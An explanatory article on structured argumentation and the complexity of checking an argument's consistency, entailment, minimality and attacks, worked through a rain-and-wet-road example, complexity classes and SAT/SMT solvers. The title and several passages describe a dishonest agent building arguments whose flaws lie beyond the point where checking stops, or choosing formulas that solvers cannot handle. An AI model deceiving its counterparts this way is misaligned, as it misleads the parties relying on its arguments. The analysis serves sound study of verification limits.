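# Why Consistency and Entailment Are Hard to Check in Structured Argumentation, and How Agents Can Exploit It

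## What must an agent check before it accepts an argument?

Structured argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that models reasoning as an exchange of arguments and counterarguments. Each argument has explicit premises, inference steps and a claim, all in a formal language, so a program can build arguments, find conflicts between them and work out which ones hold up. The models suit problems with conflicting information, such as choosing between two drugs when a patient's other illness counts against one of them. Software agents can also use the models to conduct a dialogue, in which one agent supports a claim with reasons and the other responds with its own.

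Before an agent in such a dialogue lets another agent's argument change its conclusions, it should check that the premises can all be true together and that the claim follows from them. Anyone can check a small example by hand, but a large one can require more computation than any computer can perform, and in some logics no procedure is guaranteed to finish. Agents therefore stop checking at some point, and a dishonest agent can build an argument whose defect would only be found by checking further.

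### Support, claim and three conditions

Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter gave a widely used definition of an argument in classical logic in *Towards a Logic-Based Theory of Argumentation* (2000), and developed it in detail in the chapter *Logical Argumentation* (2008). They begin with a knowledge base Δ, a finite set of formulas from which an agent builds its arguments. The formulas may express facts, opinions or hypotheses, and may come from people who disagree, so nobody expects Δ to be consistent. If Δ were consistent, no argument built from it would have a counterargument.

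An argument is a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩. The support Φ is a set of formulas from Δ, and the claim α is a single formula. The pair has to meet three conditions:

1. Φ is consistent: no contradiction follows from it (Φ ⊬ ⊥).
2. Φ entails α: whenever every formula in Φ is true, α is true as well (Φ ⊢ α).
3. Φ is minimal: take any formula out of Φ, and the rest no longer entails α.

Take the knowledge base Δ = {p, p→q, ¬q}. Let p stand for "it rained overnight" and q for "the road is wet". The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not", so Δ holds a report of rain, the statement that if it rained the road is wet, and a report that the road is dry. Two arguments from Δ will serve as the example from here on:

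- A = ⟨{p, p→q}, q⟩. The road is wet, because it rained, and if it rained the road is wet.
- B = ⟨{¬q, p→q}, ¬p⟩. It did not rain, because the road is dry, and if it had rained the road would be wet.

*Complexity of logic-based argumentation in Post's framework* restates the three conditions as satisfiability tests, which are easier to check by hand. A set of formulas is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the letters makes every formula in it true. The support Φ must be satisfiable, and Φ together with ¬α must be unsatisfiable. For each premise in Φ, the set formed by removing that premise and adding ¬α must be satisfiable. If the formulas use only two letters, there are only four assignments to try.

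| Row | p | q | p→q | ¬q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | false |
| 2 | true | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | true | true | false |
| 4 | false | false | true | true |

A passes the consistency test because row 1 makes p and p→q true together. To test entailment, the agent adds the negated claim ¬q to the support, which gives {p, p→q, ¬q}. No row makes all three true, since row 1 makes ¬q false, row 2 makes p→q false, and rows 3 and 4 make p false. A's premises therefore entail q. A is also minimal, because neither premise entails q alone. Row 4 satisfies {p→q, ¬q}, and row 2 satisfies {p, ¬q}.

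B passes the same checks. Its premises are consistent because row 4 makes both ¬q and p→q true. They entail B's claim because the claim's negation is p, and no row satisfies {¬q, p→q, p}. Both premises are needed for this entailment, since row 1 satisfies the set once ¬q is removed, and row 2 satisfies it if p→q is removed instead.

A result by Besnard and Hunter explains why both entailment tests used the same three formulas. They prove that ⟨Φ, α⟩ is an argument exactly when Φ ∪ {¬α} is a minimal inconsistent set, meaning an inconsistent set that becomes consistent when any member is removed. Strictly, this holds only if ¬α is not already among the premises. Since {p, p→q, ¬q} is such a set, one can remove any member and argue from the other two to its negation. Removing ¬q gives A, and removing p gives B. Removing p→q gives ⟨{p, ¬q}, ¬(p→q)⟩, the argument that the conditional is false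 because it rained and the road is dry.

An argument with n premises takes only n + 2 of these tests, but the truth table doubles in length with every new letter. Twenty letters need over a million rows, and a hundred need about 10³⁰. Programs have much better methods than writing out the whole table, but no known method avoids this kind of growth on every input.

### What goes wrong without each condition

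In classical logic, a contradiction entails every formula. Without the consistency condition, an agent could offer all of Δ as support for the claim that the earth is flat. The minimality condition would not rule this out, because deriving the contradiction requires all three formulas.

Besnard and Hunter give an example in which the contradiction is harder to see. Quiniou contends that Slaney was in St-Malo on a certain day, and Robin denies it. Let s mean that Slaney was there, q that Quiniou is right and r that Robin is right. Two of the formulas in the example are ¬(r→q) and ¬(s→r). The first is true only if r is true and q is false, and the second only if s is true and r is false. The two formulas therefore contradict each other, so in classical logic they entail any claim, including that the speaker is the Pope. An agent has to work out what both formulas imply about r before it can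 find the contradiction.

Whether an argument's premises must be consistent depends on the logic. *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments*, a 2014 tutorial by the same two authors, drops this condition for paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. An agent using such a logic may want to see the arguments for and against a claim even when their premises conflict.

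The entailment condition requires an argument's premises to entail its claim, so any hidden premise the argument relies on must be stated. For example, someone argues that Chemnitz cannot host the Summer Olympics because it is a small city and only a major city can host them. This does not follow, because the premises don't rule out a city that is both small and major. A formal version has to add that no small city is a major one. People often leave out such obvious premises, but an agent that accepts the argument without them has accepted a claim on grounds that nobody has stated and that nobody can therefore contest.

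Minimality requires that an argument include only the premises needed to derive its claim. Besnard and Hunter imagine someone who argues, "I must quit my job because I like paprika and I am retiring, and if I retire I must quit." The premises are consistent and entail the claim, but liking paprika is irrelevant to it. Leaving out such premises shows exactly which reasons support the claim and prevents attacks on premises the argument doesn't need. Besnard and Hunter say that minimality is not an absolute requirement, and other frameworks do without it.

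### How one argument attacks another

B attacks A because B's claim, ¬p, contradicts A's premise p. A also attacks B, because A's claim, q, contradicts B's premise ¬q. An argument can also attack several premises jointly without denying any one of them. *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* gives the example of someone who calls a flight good because it is both cheap and luxurious. The counterargument is that the flight cannot be both, but it doesn't specify which premise is false.

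The bare report ⟨{¬q}, ¬q⟩, "the road is dry", attacks A's claim without mentioning its premises. But in classical logic, A's premises entail q, so establishing ¬q also shows that those premises cannot all be true. An attack on a premise, however, need not refute the claim. For example, from the knowledge base {a∧b, ¬b}, where ∧ means "and", an agent can argue for a. The formula ¬b attacks the premise of that argument, but nothing in the knowledge base supports ¬a.

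Some arguments can be attacked at the inference step itself. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) gives an example in which Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam this morning. Witnesses usually tell the truth, so we conclude that John was in Amsterdam. We then learn that John is a suspect in a robbery committed in London that same morning, and that Jan is his friend. This undermines the inference from Jan's testimony to the conclusion, though Jan still said what he said and the new information does not by itself show that John was elsewhere. Only a step that holds by default can be attacked this way, because anyone who accepts the premises of a deductive step must accept its conclusion.

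The technical names for these attacks can mean different things in different papers, so it is safer to say what each attack targets. Besnard and Hunter use "undercut" for an attack on premises, while Modgil and Prakken use it for an attack on an inference step.

### The graph of arguments and the grounded extension

In 1995, Phan Minh Dung proposed ignoring what arguments contain once the arguments and the attacks between them have been identified. The arguments become points in a directed graph, and the attacks become arrows. An extension is a set of arguments that an agent can accept together, and each semantics is a different rule for picking such sets.

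Dvořák and Dunne's *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity* defines extensions using two notions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member, and it defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of it. A complete extension is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. The largest complete extensions are called preferred extensions, and a graph may have several. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, which is its smallest complete extension. On a finite graph, an agent can compute the grounded extension by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever they defend, and repeating until there is nothing new to add.

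In a graph with only A and B, which attack each other, no argument is unattacked, so the procedure stops at once and the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {A} and {B}. A cautious agent therefore draws no conclusion about the rain, while a bolder one may accept either A or B.

If we add an argument C, a traffic camera reading that both agents have agreed not to dispute, its conclusion q attacks B's premise ¬q. The procedure accepts C first because nothing attacks it. C defends A by attacking B, A's only attacker, so the procedure accepts A next and leaves out B. The grounded extension is {C, A}.

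This procedure never examined C's support or claim. If C's support had been inconsistent, the procedure would still have accepted A and not B. Dvořák and Dunne divide argumentation into three stages. The first builds the arguments and finds their conflicts, the second selects sets of arguments, and the third reads off the conclusions. Checks on support and claim belong to the first stage, and the later stages use its results without repeating the checks.

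### Three families of structured argumentation

Classical deductive argumentation, the approach of Besnard and Hunter, imposes all three conditions. Its strength is that it can express "or", "every" and reasoning backwards from a false consequent, as B does. An argument consists only of its support and its claim. As *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* notes, it includes no proof of the claim from the premises, so an agent that receives the argument has to find out for itself whether one exists.

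ASPIC+ is a framework in which users specify their own argumentation systems. Anyone who accepts the premises of a strict rule (→) must accept its conclusion, while the conclusion of a defeasible rule (⇒) holds only by default. The knowledge base contains axioms, which no argument can attack, and ordinary premises, which are open to attack. The camera reading in C would be an axiom. An argument is a tree of rule applications with premises at the leaves. Other arguments can attack its ordinary premises, the conclusions of its defeasible steps, and the defeasible steps themselves. If the user supplies a preference order, it decides whether attacks on premises and conclusions succeed. Attacks on a defeasible step succeed regardless of preferences.

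Replacing p→q with a defeasible rule p ⇒ q, "if it rained, the road is normally wet", changes the rain example in ASPIC+. The report of a dry road then attacks the conclusion of A's defeasible step, and the information that a tarpaulin covered the road overnight attacks the step itself. B can no longer be constructed, because a defeasible rule does not automatically provide its contrapositive. Someone would have to add a separate rule from ¬q to ¬p.

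Instead of a single entailment condition, ASPIC+ requires each step of an argument to apply one of the system's rules. The strict rules typically encode inference in some deductive logic, as D'Agostino and Modgil point out in *A Fully Rational Account of Structured Argumentation Under Resource Bounds*. If that logic is classical, an agent that receives a strict step still has to decide whether the step's premises entail its conclusion.

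ASPIC+ does not require arguments to be minimal in Besnard and Hunter's sense. It requires only that an argument use every premise and rule it contains. *Two forms of minimality in ASPIC+* (Li, Cohen and Parsons, 2017) gives an example that meets this requirement but is not minimal. The argument infers c from a and b, infers b again from c, and then draws its conclusion from b and d. A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion directly from b and d. One reason not to require minimality is that a default that draws on more information can be stronger, so requiring the fewest premises could rule out the stronger argument.

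The basic definition of an ASPIC+ argument does not require consistency. In an example from D'Agostino and Modgil, a defeasible rule yields a, and ¬a is an ordinary premise. The premise ¬a entails ¬a ∨ b, which together with a entails b, and b then supports an attack on an argument unrelated to a. The whole chain counts as one argument, although it relies on both a and ¬a.

Assumption-based argumentation, described in Toni's *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, builds everything from rules, assumptions and a contrary for each assumption. It has only strict rules, as Modgil and Prakken note in *Abstract Rule-based Argumentation*, so only the assumptions are open to doubt. One argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption that the other uses. In the usual "flat" version, where no rule concludes an assumption, one can evaluate sets of assumptions instead of sets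 of arguments and get equivalent results, as Diller et al. (2021) explain. In the rain example, p and "dry" would be assumptions. One rule would lead from p to "wet", the contrary of "dry", and another from "dry" to "no rain", the contrary of p. An argument is a derivation that the receiver can follow rule by rule. Its support need not be minimal, and there is no separate consistency condition, so an argument may rest on assumptions that conflict. The semantics must then keep that argument out of the extensions.

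### A scale for hard problems

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how fast the worst-case work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The classes below apply mostly to yes-or-no questions, and a delivery firm's problems illustrate nearly all of them.

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input size. By convention, these problems are called tractable. Sorting parcels by postcode is an example, though the speed depends on the method. Dvořák and Dunne compare ways to sort 100 numbers. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order takes about 10,000 steps, so even a machine that performs 100 steps a second finishes in about two minutes. Trying every possible order could take 100! steps, a number with 158 digits, which is too many for even a much faster machine.

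NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short witness that one can check quickly, however long it takes to find. One example is whether there is a round trip of at most 500 kilometres through all the firm's towns, since anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. The standard example from logic is satisfiability, where the witness is a satisfying assignment, such as row 1 for A.

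In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short witness. Suppose the question is whether every round trip is longer than 500 kilometres. A single route of 480 kilometres shows that the answer is "no", but showing that it is "yes" seems to require accounting for all the routes. Checking whether a formula is true under every assignment is also a coNP problem, as is checking whether a set of formulas is unsatisfiable.

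A DP problem combines an NP question with a coNP question, and its answer is "yes" only if both answers are "yes". For example, the shortest round trip is exactly 500 kilometres if there is a route of that length (the NP question) and no route is shorter (the coNP question).

A problem in Σ2p, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, is to decide whether some choice works in every case. For example, a firm might need to know whether it can site its depots so that its vans can still reach every town whichever roads snow closes, up to some number. Even if someone guesses the right sites, they still have to show that the sites work for every combination of closures. In the logical version, the problem is to decide whether some assignment to one group of letters makes a formula true under all assignments to another group.

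Undecidable problems are outside this scale because no program can answer them correctly on every input, however long it runs. The classic example is determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Entailment in first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" to the connectives used here, is also undecidable.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast method for solving a complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in its class. In full propositional logic, checking consistency is NP-complete, checking entailment is coNP-complete, checking all three conditions together is DP-complete, and finding a support in a knowledge base is Σ2p-complete.

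Calling such problems intractable relies on the conjectures that P differs from NP and that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are distinct. Dvořák and Dunne report that both are widely believed, but nobody has proved either. Undecidability results have been proved without these conjectures. All these complexity classes describe the worst case, so a problem can be NP-complete even if most of the inputs an agent meets in practice are easy.

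## How hard are these checks in classical logic?

When a check is complete for a complexity class, its membership in the class shows an agent what evidence would settle it. Its hardness means that no method is fast on every input, unless every problem in the class has a fast method.

### Consistency and entailment

Checking consistency is in NP because a satisfying assignment serves as a witness. Creignou, Egly and Schmidt (2018), in *Complexity Classifications for logic-based Argumentation*, credit Stephen Cook with proving in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, even for lists of clauses that must all be true and that each join up to three letters or negated letters with "or". The premises of a support can be any such list, so checking supports for consistency is at least as hard as Cook's problem.

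Entailment is in coNP because one assignment that makes the premises true and the claim false shows that it fails. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) point out in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* that it is also coNP-complete. Unsatisfiability reduces to entailment because a formula ψ is unsatisfiable exactly when it entails the contradiction p∧¬p.

An agent can therefore show others that a support is consistent, or that an entailment fails, by giving a single assignment. A valid entailment also has a proof, but the proof may be very long. No known proof system gives every valid entailment a short proof that is quick to check. If one existed, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

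In *Encoding Deductive Argumentation in Quantified Boolean Formulae*, Besnard, Hunter and Woltran (2008) express both checks as quantified Boolean formulae. A quantified Boolean formula is an ordinary formula preceded by "for some value of" (∃) or "for every value of" (∀) for each of its letters. In the rain example, A's support is consistent because ∃p∃q(p ∧ (p→q)) is true, and it entails q because ∀p∀q((p ∧ (p→q)) → q) is true. Deciding whether such a formula is true is NP-complete if all the quantifiers are ∃ and coNP-complete if all are ∀, and each further switch between ∃ and ∀ moves the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Besnard and colleagues credit this result to Celia Wrathall (1976).

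### Verifying a whole argument

An argument with n premises must pass n + 2 tests. All but the entailment test check whether some set of formulas is satisfiable, so a list of n + 1 assignments, one per test, can show that the argument passes all of these. For A, the list is row 1 for the support itself, row 4 for the support without p, and row 2 for the support without p→q. Such a list can be checked quickly, so these tests form a single NP question. Adding the coNP question of entailment makes verification a DP problem.

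The bundle stays small because minimality needs only one test per premise. The definition requires that no smaller set of premises entail the claim, and a support with 40 premises has about a trillion subsets. But in classical logic, adding premises never cancels a conclusion, so if any smaller subset entails the claim, some set that lacks just one premise does too. Besnard and colleagues therefore test only the 40 sets that each leave out one premise.

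*Complexity of logic-based argumentation in Post's framework* proves DP-hardness using Critical-Sat, the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses is unsatisfiable but becomes satisfiable when any one clause is removed. In full propositional logic, the list translates into a pair whose support is every clause except the last and whose claim is the negation of the last clause. By Besnard and Hunter's result on minimal inconsistent sets, this pair is an argument exactly when the answer to Critical-Sat is "yes". For example, the clauses p, ¬p∨q and ¬q give the support {p, ¬p∨q} and the claim q, which is argument A with its conditional written as an "or".

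An agent that dropped the minimality condition would save n tests, but checking consistency and entailment would still be DP-complete. *Facets in Argumentation* (2025) gives the standard DP problem as deciding whether one formula, φ, is satisfiable and another, ψ, is unsatisfiable. If the letters are renamed so that the formulas share none, this is equivalent to deciding whether {φ} is a consistent support for ¬ψ. The set {φ} is consistent exactly when φ is satisfiable. If it is, then φ entails ¬ψ exactly when ψ is unsatisfiable, because φ does not restrict the letters of ψ.

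### Finding a support for a claim

So far the agent has been given a support to check. It has to find one itself if it wants to defend a claim or see whether its own knowledge base contains an argument for what it has just heard. Parsons and colleagues proved that deciding whether a support exists is Σ2p-complete.

The problem belongs to Σ2p because it has the form "some choice works in every case". The choice is a subset of the knowledge base and a truth assignment that satisfies it, which shows that the subset is consistent. The cases are all the truth assignments, since the claim must be true in every one that satisfies the subset. Requiring the subset to be minimal doesn't change this, because an agent can reduce any consistent set that entails the claim to a minimal one by removing superfluous premises one at a time.

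The hardness proof starts from a quantified formula of the form "there are values for the letters in X such that, for all values of the letters in Y, φ is true". The knowledge base contains both x and ¬x for each letter x in X, and nothing about the letters in Y. The claim is φ. A consistent subset can include x or ¬x but not both, so choosing a support means choosing values for the letters in X. Because the support doesn't restrict the letters in Y, it entails φ only if φ is true for all values of those letters.

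Parsons and colleagues give a small example formula, φ = (x∨y) ∧ (x∨¬y), with X = {x} and Y = {y}. The knowledge base is {x, ¬x}, which has four subsets.

| Subset | Consistent? | Does it entail φ? |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | yes | no, because φ is false when x is false |
| {x} | yes | yes, because x makes both halves true |
| {¬x} | yes | no, because φ then requires both y and ¬y |
| {x, ¬x} | no | yes, but only because a contradiction entails everything |

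The subset {x} is a support for φ because setting x to true makes φ true for both values of y, so the quantified formula is true. If φ is instead (x∨y) ∧ (¬x∨¬y), it is true when exactly one of x and y is true. Neither {x} nor {¬x} entails this φ, since the first also requires y to be false and the second requires y to be true. The empty set doesn't entail it either, so the claim has no support. The quantified formula is also false, since no value of x makes φ true for both values of y.

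With more letters, a support may leave some letter x in X without a value. The claim must then hold whether x is true or false, so the agent can add either x or ¬x without losing the entailment. The correspondence between supports and choices therefore still holds.

Parsons and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a support is minimal is Π2p-complete (Π2p is the complementary class to Σ2p), whereas the minimality tests above were in NP. The difference again arises because the given set may be inconsistent. The test must then determine whether any smaller consistent set entails the claim, which for a set such as {x, ¬x} amounts to searching for a support from scratch. An agent can avoid this harder problem by testing consistency first and rejecting the argument if the test fails.

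To see how Σ2p differs from NP, suppose an agent could get the answer to any satisfiability question in one step. Verifying an argument would then be easy, since it takes only n + 2 such questions. Finding a support would still be as hard as an NP-complete problem, because the agent would have to search through the subsets and ask one or more questions about each.

Besnard and colleagues also describe a translation in the opposite direction, from arguments to quantified formulas. They give each formula in the knowledge base a new letter that acts as a switch. The formula counts as a premise when the switch is true and has no effect when it is false. For the knowledge base {p, p→q} and the claim q, the two switches have four possible settings, and q follows only when both are true. Other parts of the encoding express consistency and minimality, so an agent can give the whole search to an existing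 solver for quantified formulas. The agent then doesn't need its own search program, but the worst-case complexity stays the same.

Searching for a support is closely related to abduction, which looks for hypotheses that would explain an observation, as in medical diagnosis. Creignou and colleagues translate each problem into the other. To turn a diagnosis problem into a search for a support, they put the general medical knowledge and the possible hypotheses in the knowledge base, and use "the observation and the general knowledge" as the claim. Because the claim includes the general knowledge, a support can't use hypotheses which that knowledge rules out to explain the observation. An agent that looks for a support in classical logic is therefore solving a problem as hard as diagnosis.

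Several related questions are just as hard, and some may be harder. Creignou and colleagues report that deciding whether some argument for a claim uses a particular formula is Σ2p-complete. Parsons and colleagues prove the same for deciding whether the knowledge base contains an argument that attacks a premise of a given argument. The agent must rule out such counterarguments before it can treat an argument as unopposed, and doing so is Π2p-complete. A complete argument tree records all the counterarguments to an argument, all the counterarguments to those, and so on. Besnard and colleagues place decision problems about such trees in Σ3p, one level higher, but give this only as an upper bound.

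### Checking the arrows of an attack graph

An agent that starts from a graph someone else has built can compute the grounded extension in polynomial time. But the result is reliable only if the graph's arrows are correct, and verifying them requires the same logical checks.

*On the Complexity of Linking Deductive and Abstract Argument Systems* (Wooldridge, Dunne and Parsons, 2006) studies this case. In its model, one argument attacks another if its claim is logically equivalent to the negation of one of the other's premises. Deciding whether a single attack holds is coNP-complete. In the rain example, B's attack on A is easy to see because B's claim is ¬p and A's premise is p. But B's claim could have been any formula equivalent to ¬p, and recognising that equivalence can be as hard as checking entailment.

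Wooldridge and colleagues keep only one of the three conditions on arguments, that the support entail the claim. They drop the requirements that the support be consistent and minimal. They regard minimality as mostly an aesthetic criterion. They consider consistency more important and concede that without it their analysis admits some cases with no useful interpretation, but they say this does not invalidate the results.

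A small example confirms that the difficulty does not come from the missing conditions. Let ψ be any formula that contains neither r nor s, and take two arguments that each consist of a bare assertion:

- D = ⟨{¬r ∨ (s∧ψ)}, ¬r ∨ (s∧ψ)⟩
- E = ⟨{r}, r⟩

Both are consistent and minimal, whatever ψ is. If ψ is unsatisfiable, the part in brackets is never true, so D's claim is equivalent to ¬r and D attacks E. If some assignment satisfies ψ, then D's claim and r can be true together, so D does not attack E. Deciding whether D attacks E is therefore the same as deciding whether ψ is unsatisfiable.

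Wooldridge and colleagues ask whether a whole graph is sound, meaning that every arrow in it is a real attack, and whether it is complete, meaning that it shows every real attack between its arguments. Checking soundness is coNP-complete, checking completeness is NP-complete, and checking both together is DP-complete.

These classes imply that a false arrow in a graph is easier to expose than a missing one. Whoever finds a false arrow can expose it by giving, for each premise of the attacked argument, one assignment that shows the attacker's claim is not equivalent to that premise's negation. To prove that an arrow is missing, an objector has to show that the attacker's claim and the negation of some premise agree under every assignment. There may be no short way to do that, even for an agent that already knows about the omission.

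Either kind of error can change what the agent accepts. In the rain example with the camera reading C, the correct grounded extension is {C, A}. If the graph has one false arrow from B to C, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. If the graph instead omits the two arrows that point at B, nothing attacks B, and the grounded extension becomes {B, C}. The agent then accepts both the camera reading that the road is wet and an argument whose premise is that the road is dry.

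The number of tests grows quickly with the size of the graph. A graph with 50 arguments has 2,500 ordered pairs, counting each argument paired with itself. If each argument has three premises, a full check involves up to 7,500 equivalence tests, plus verification of the 50 arguments themselves. Some of the tests will be trivial, but one hard pair is enough to delay the whole check.

The agent also cannot solve the problem by building the full graph from its own knowledge base. Wooldridge and colleagues count the arguments in a set that contains every possible claim once, treating equivalent claims as the same, and get 2 to the power of the number of assignments that make the knowledge base false. For A's two premises, three of the four rows make at least one premise false, which gives 2³, or eight, different claims. For ten letters and a knowledge base that only one assignment satisfies,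 the number is 2¹⁰²³, which has 308 digits. Any graph that an agent works with in practice is therefore a selection of arguments, and the tests for soundness and completeness cover only that selection.

### First-order logic

Propositional letters stand for whole statements, so they cannot express "every bridge on this route is closed" without a separate letter for each bridge. First-order logic can, which is why argumentation researchers use it. *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* (2018) allows first-order formulas in arguments and gives an example that applies a general rule to the number 77. A simple argument of this kind is that 77 is not a multiple of ten, because every multiple of ten is even and 77 is not.

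Although an agent can check this argument in a few steps, no program can check every first-order argument. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved this in 1936. Truth tables don't work here because a first-order formula can describe infinitely many possible situations, some of which contain infinitely many things.

A program can still eventually confirm any valid first-order entailment. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 established that every such entailment has a finite proof, so the program can list all possible proofs from the premises in order of length and stop when it reaches one that ends in the claim. If the entailment is invalid, the program may run forever, and no general method can determine in advance whether it will.

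When checking consistency, the program will eventually derive a contradiction if the premises are inconsistent, but it may run forever if they are consistent. A second program can sometimes help by looking for a finite situation in which all the premises are true, but some consistent premises have no such situation. An example is the following three statements about a relation "comes before": nothing comes before itself; if one thing comes before a second and the second comes before a third, then the first comes before the third; and everything comes before something. The whole numbers in their usual order satisfy all three, but no finite collection does, because some member would have nothing after it. Neither a search for a contradiction nor a search for a finite example will therefore succeed on these statements.

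A person can think of the whole numbers and see that these statements are consistent. A program could include a rule for such cases, but no set of rules can cover every case.

| Check | If the answer is "yes" | If the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The premises are consistent | the search may never end | the search finds a contradiction |
| The premises entail the claim | the search finds a proof | the search may never end |
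| No premise is superfluous | the search may never end | the search finds a proof that does without one |

An agent therefore may never get an answer, whether the argument is good or bad. To accept an argument, it has to confirm consistency, and that check may never finish. If the argument's only fault is that its claim does not follow, the search for a proof may also go on forever.

If an agent stops such a search after an hour without finding a contradiction, or a proof, it can rule one out only among the derivations it has examined, not among longer ones. There is also no formula for calculating how long it would have to search before it could rule one out entirely. With such a formula, the agent could search up to that point and then answer "no", and the problem would be decidable after all.

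Experience may still give the agent some evidence. If it has checked thousands of similar supports and found every contradiction within a minute, searching a new support for an hour without finding one is a reason to think it is consistent. This inference assumes that the new argument resembles the earlier ones, and the agent cannot rely on that when the sender has an interest in the result.

An unfinished propositional check is different, because the truth table sets an upper limit on the work. An agent that stops early knows that a definite answer exists and roughly how much computation would guarantee it. But the only assignment that matters may be one it hasn't checked. With 40 letters, a brute-force search that has tried a billion assignments has covered less than a thousandth of them.

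### Brute force and modern solvers

Suppose that a computer can test a billion assignments per second. With 40 letters there are about 1.1 trillion assignments, so the computer needs 18 minutes to try them all. With 60 letters there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and it needs over 36 years. A thousand such computers could test all the 60-letter assignments in about two weeks, but ten more letters would raise the time to 37 years. Finding a support by brute force takes even longer, because the computer has to test subsets of formulas as well. A knowledge base with 40 formulas over 40 letters has 2⁴⁰ subsets, and testing each under every assignment would take one computer about 38 million years.

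SAT solvers, the programs that test propositional formulas for consistency, are much faster than brute force on most inputs. They skip most of the truth table by working out what follows from the values already fixed. For example, to test whether the premises p₁, p₁→p₂, p₂→p₃ and so on up to p₅₉→p₆₀ entail the claim p₆₀, a solver adds ¬p₆₀ and looks for a contradiction. The first premise makes p₁ true, which makes p₂ true, and the solver reaches a contradiction after about 60 such steps, whereas brute force would need 36 years.

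When nothing more follows, the solver picks a value for some letter and continues. If this leads to a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. In a formula with 60 letters, a clause that forbids one combination of five values rules out 2⁵⁵ assignments at once, or one thirty-second of the truth table. Engineers use such solvers to verify hardware and software, with formulas of many thousands of letters.

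SMT solvers extend the same approach to formulas that also contain arithmetic. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) ran five solver configurations on 519 linear-arithmetic problems from that year's SMT-COMP, the annual competition for these solvers, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per problem. Only eight problems were solved by none of the configurations. All five solved 483, and on those, one solver in its default settings averaged 28 seconds per problem.

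That record is impressive, but we cannot infer from it how often an agent would fail to check an argument. The problems are about arithmetic and were not written to resemble the supports and claims of a dialogue. The developers had also used 194 of the 519 problems for tuning, and had picked those because they separated good configurations from bad ones within ten seconds, so it is no surprise that nearly all of those 194 were solved within a limit 120 times as long. The remaining 28 problems, which some configurations solved and others did not, may be more relevant to argumentation. If two honest agents with different solvers and the same time limit received the same argument, only one of them might finish checking it.

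None of this conflicts with the complexity results, because they describe the worst case. If P differs from NP, every method for testing consistency is slow on infinitely many formulas, but we can't infer from NP-completeness how large those formulas are or how often they occur. Small arguments are easy to check, since even brute force can handle 20 letters in about a millisecond. Length alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since an argument with a thousand premises over ten letters needs a truth table of only 1,024 rows. *Parameterized Complexity of Logic-Based Argumentation in Schaefer's Framework* (2021) starts from this point and studies how the difficulty of finding and checking arguments depends on other features of the input.

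Parsons and colleagues concluded that a direct implementation of their dialogues in full propositional logic would be intractable, and attributed the high complexity to the computation needed to establish proofs. That conclusion is now too pessimistic for many formulas that people write in practice, because solvers can handle them. But an agent that accepts arbitrary propositional formulas still cannot guarantee that it will check every argument within a fixed time. The sender chooses the formulas and may know of some that the standard solvers cannot handle. To obtain a guarantee, the agents would have to restrict the formulas they exchange.

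## Which parts of propositional logic make the checks cheaper?

To find an argument for a claim, an agent must choose a set of premises and check that the set is consistent and entails the claim. Creignou and colleagues trace the difficulty of this search in full propositional logic to these two tasks, and show how hard the search still is when restricting the formulas makes one of them easy.

If the formulas are simple enough for fast consistency and entailment tests, only choosing the premises is hard. Deciding whether a claim has a support is then in NP, because a proposed set of premises can be checked quickly. A restriction may instead guarantee that the whole knowledge base is consistent. The agent then doesn't need to choose premises, because adding more never invalidates an entailment. A support exists exactly when the whole knowledge base entails the claim, so the problem reduces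 to one entailment test, which is in coNP. If both the choice and the tests are easy, the problem is in P.

### Schaefer's types of constraint

In 1978, Thomas Schaefer classified formulas by the constraints they contain. A constraint limits the values that a few letters can take together. For example, a∨b rules out both letters being false. The agents fix a finite list of permitted constraints, called the constraint language, and every premise and claim must be a conjunction of constraints from that list. The table lists the relevant types, where a literal is a letter or its negation.

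| Type | Condition | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn | at most one literal is not negated | ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c | if a and b, then c |
| Dual Horn | at most one literal is negated | ¬a ∨ b ∨ c | if a, then b or c |
| Two-literal | at most two literals | a ∨ b | a or b |
| Linear equation | an odd (or even) number of the letters is true | a ⊕ b ⊕ c = 1 | one or all three of a, b and c |
| Trivially satisfiable | true when every letter is true, or when every letter is false | ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c ∨ d | if a and b, then c or d |

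Each of the first four types has a fast consistency test. For Horn clauses, the agent starts with every letter false and makes a letter true only when a clause forces it to. The premises are inconsistent only if this process violates a clause whose literals are all negated. The test for dual Horn clauses is the same, with true and false swapped. In a two-literal clause, making one literal false forces the other to be true, so the agent can try a value and follow the consequences. For linear equations, the agent can use Gaussian elimination, which combines equations to remove one unknown at a time.

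For these types, entailment is no harder to check than consistency. The agent negates the constraints in the claim one at a time and adds each negation to the premises as before. The negation of a clause is a list of single literals, each of which counts as a Horn, dual Horn and two-literal clause. The negation of a linear equation is another linear equation. The consistency test for the type therefore still applies.

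A constraint language is a Schaefer language if all its constraints share one of the first four types. Mixing types can make consistency harder to check. For example, a∨b∨c is dual Horn and ¬a∨¬b∨¬c is Horn, but checking consistency is NP-complete in a language that permits both. Similarly, a language is trivially satisfiable only if setting every variable to true satisfies all its constraints, or setting every variable to false does.

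### Existence, verification and relevance

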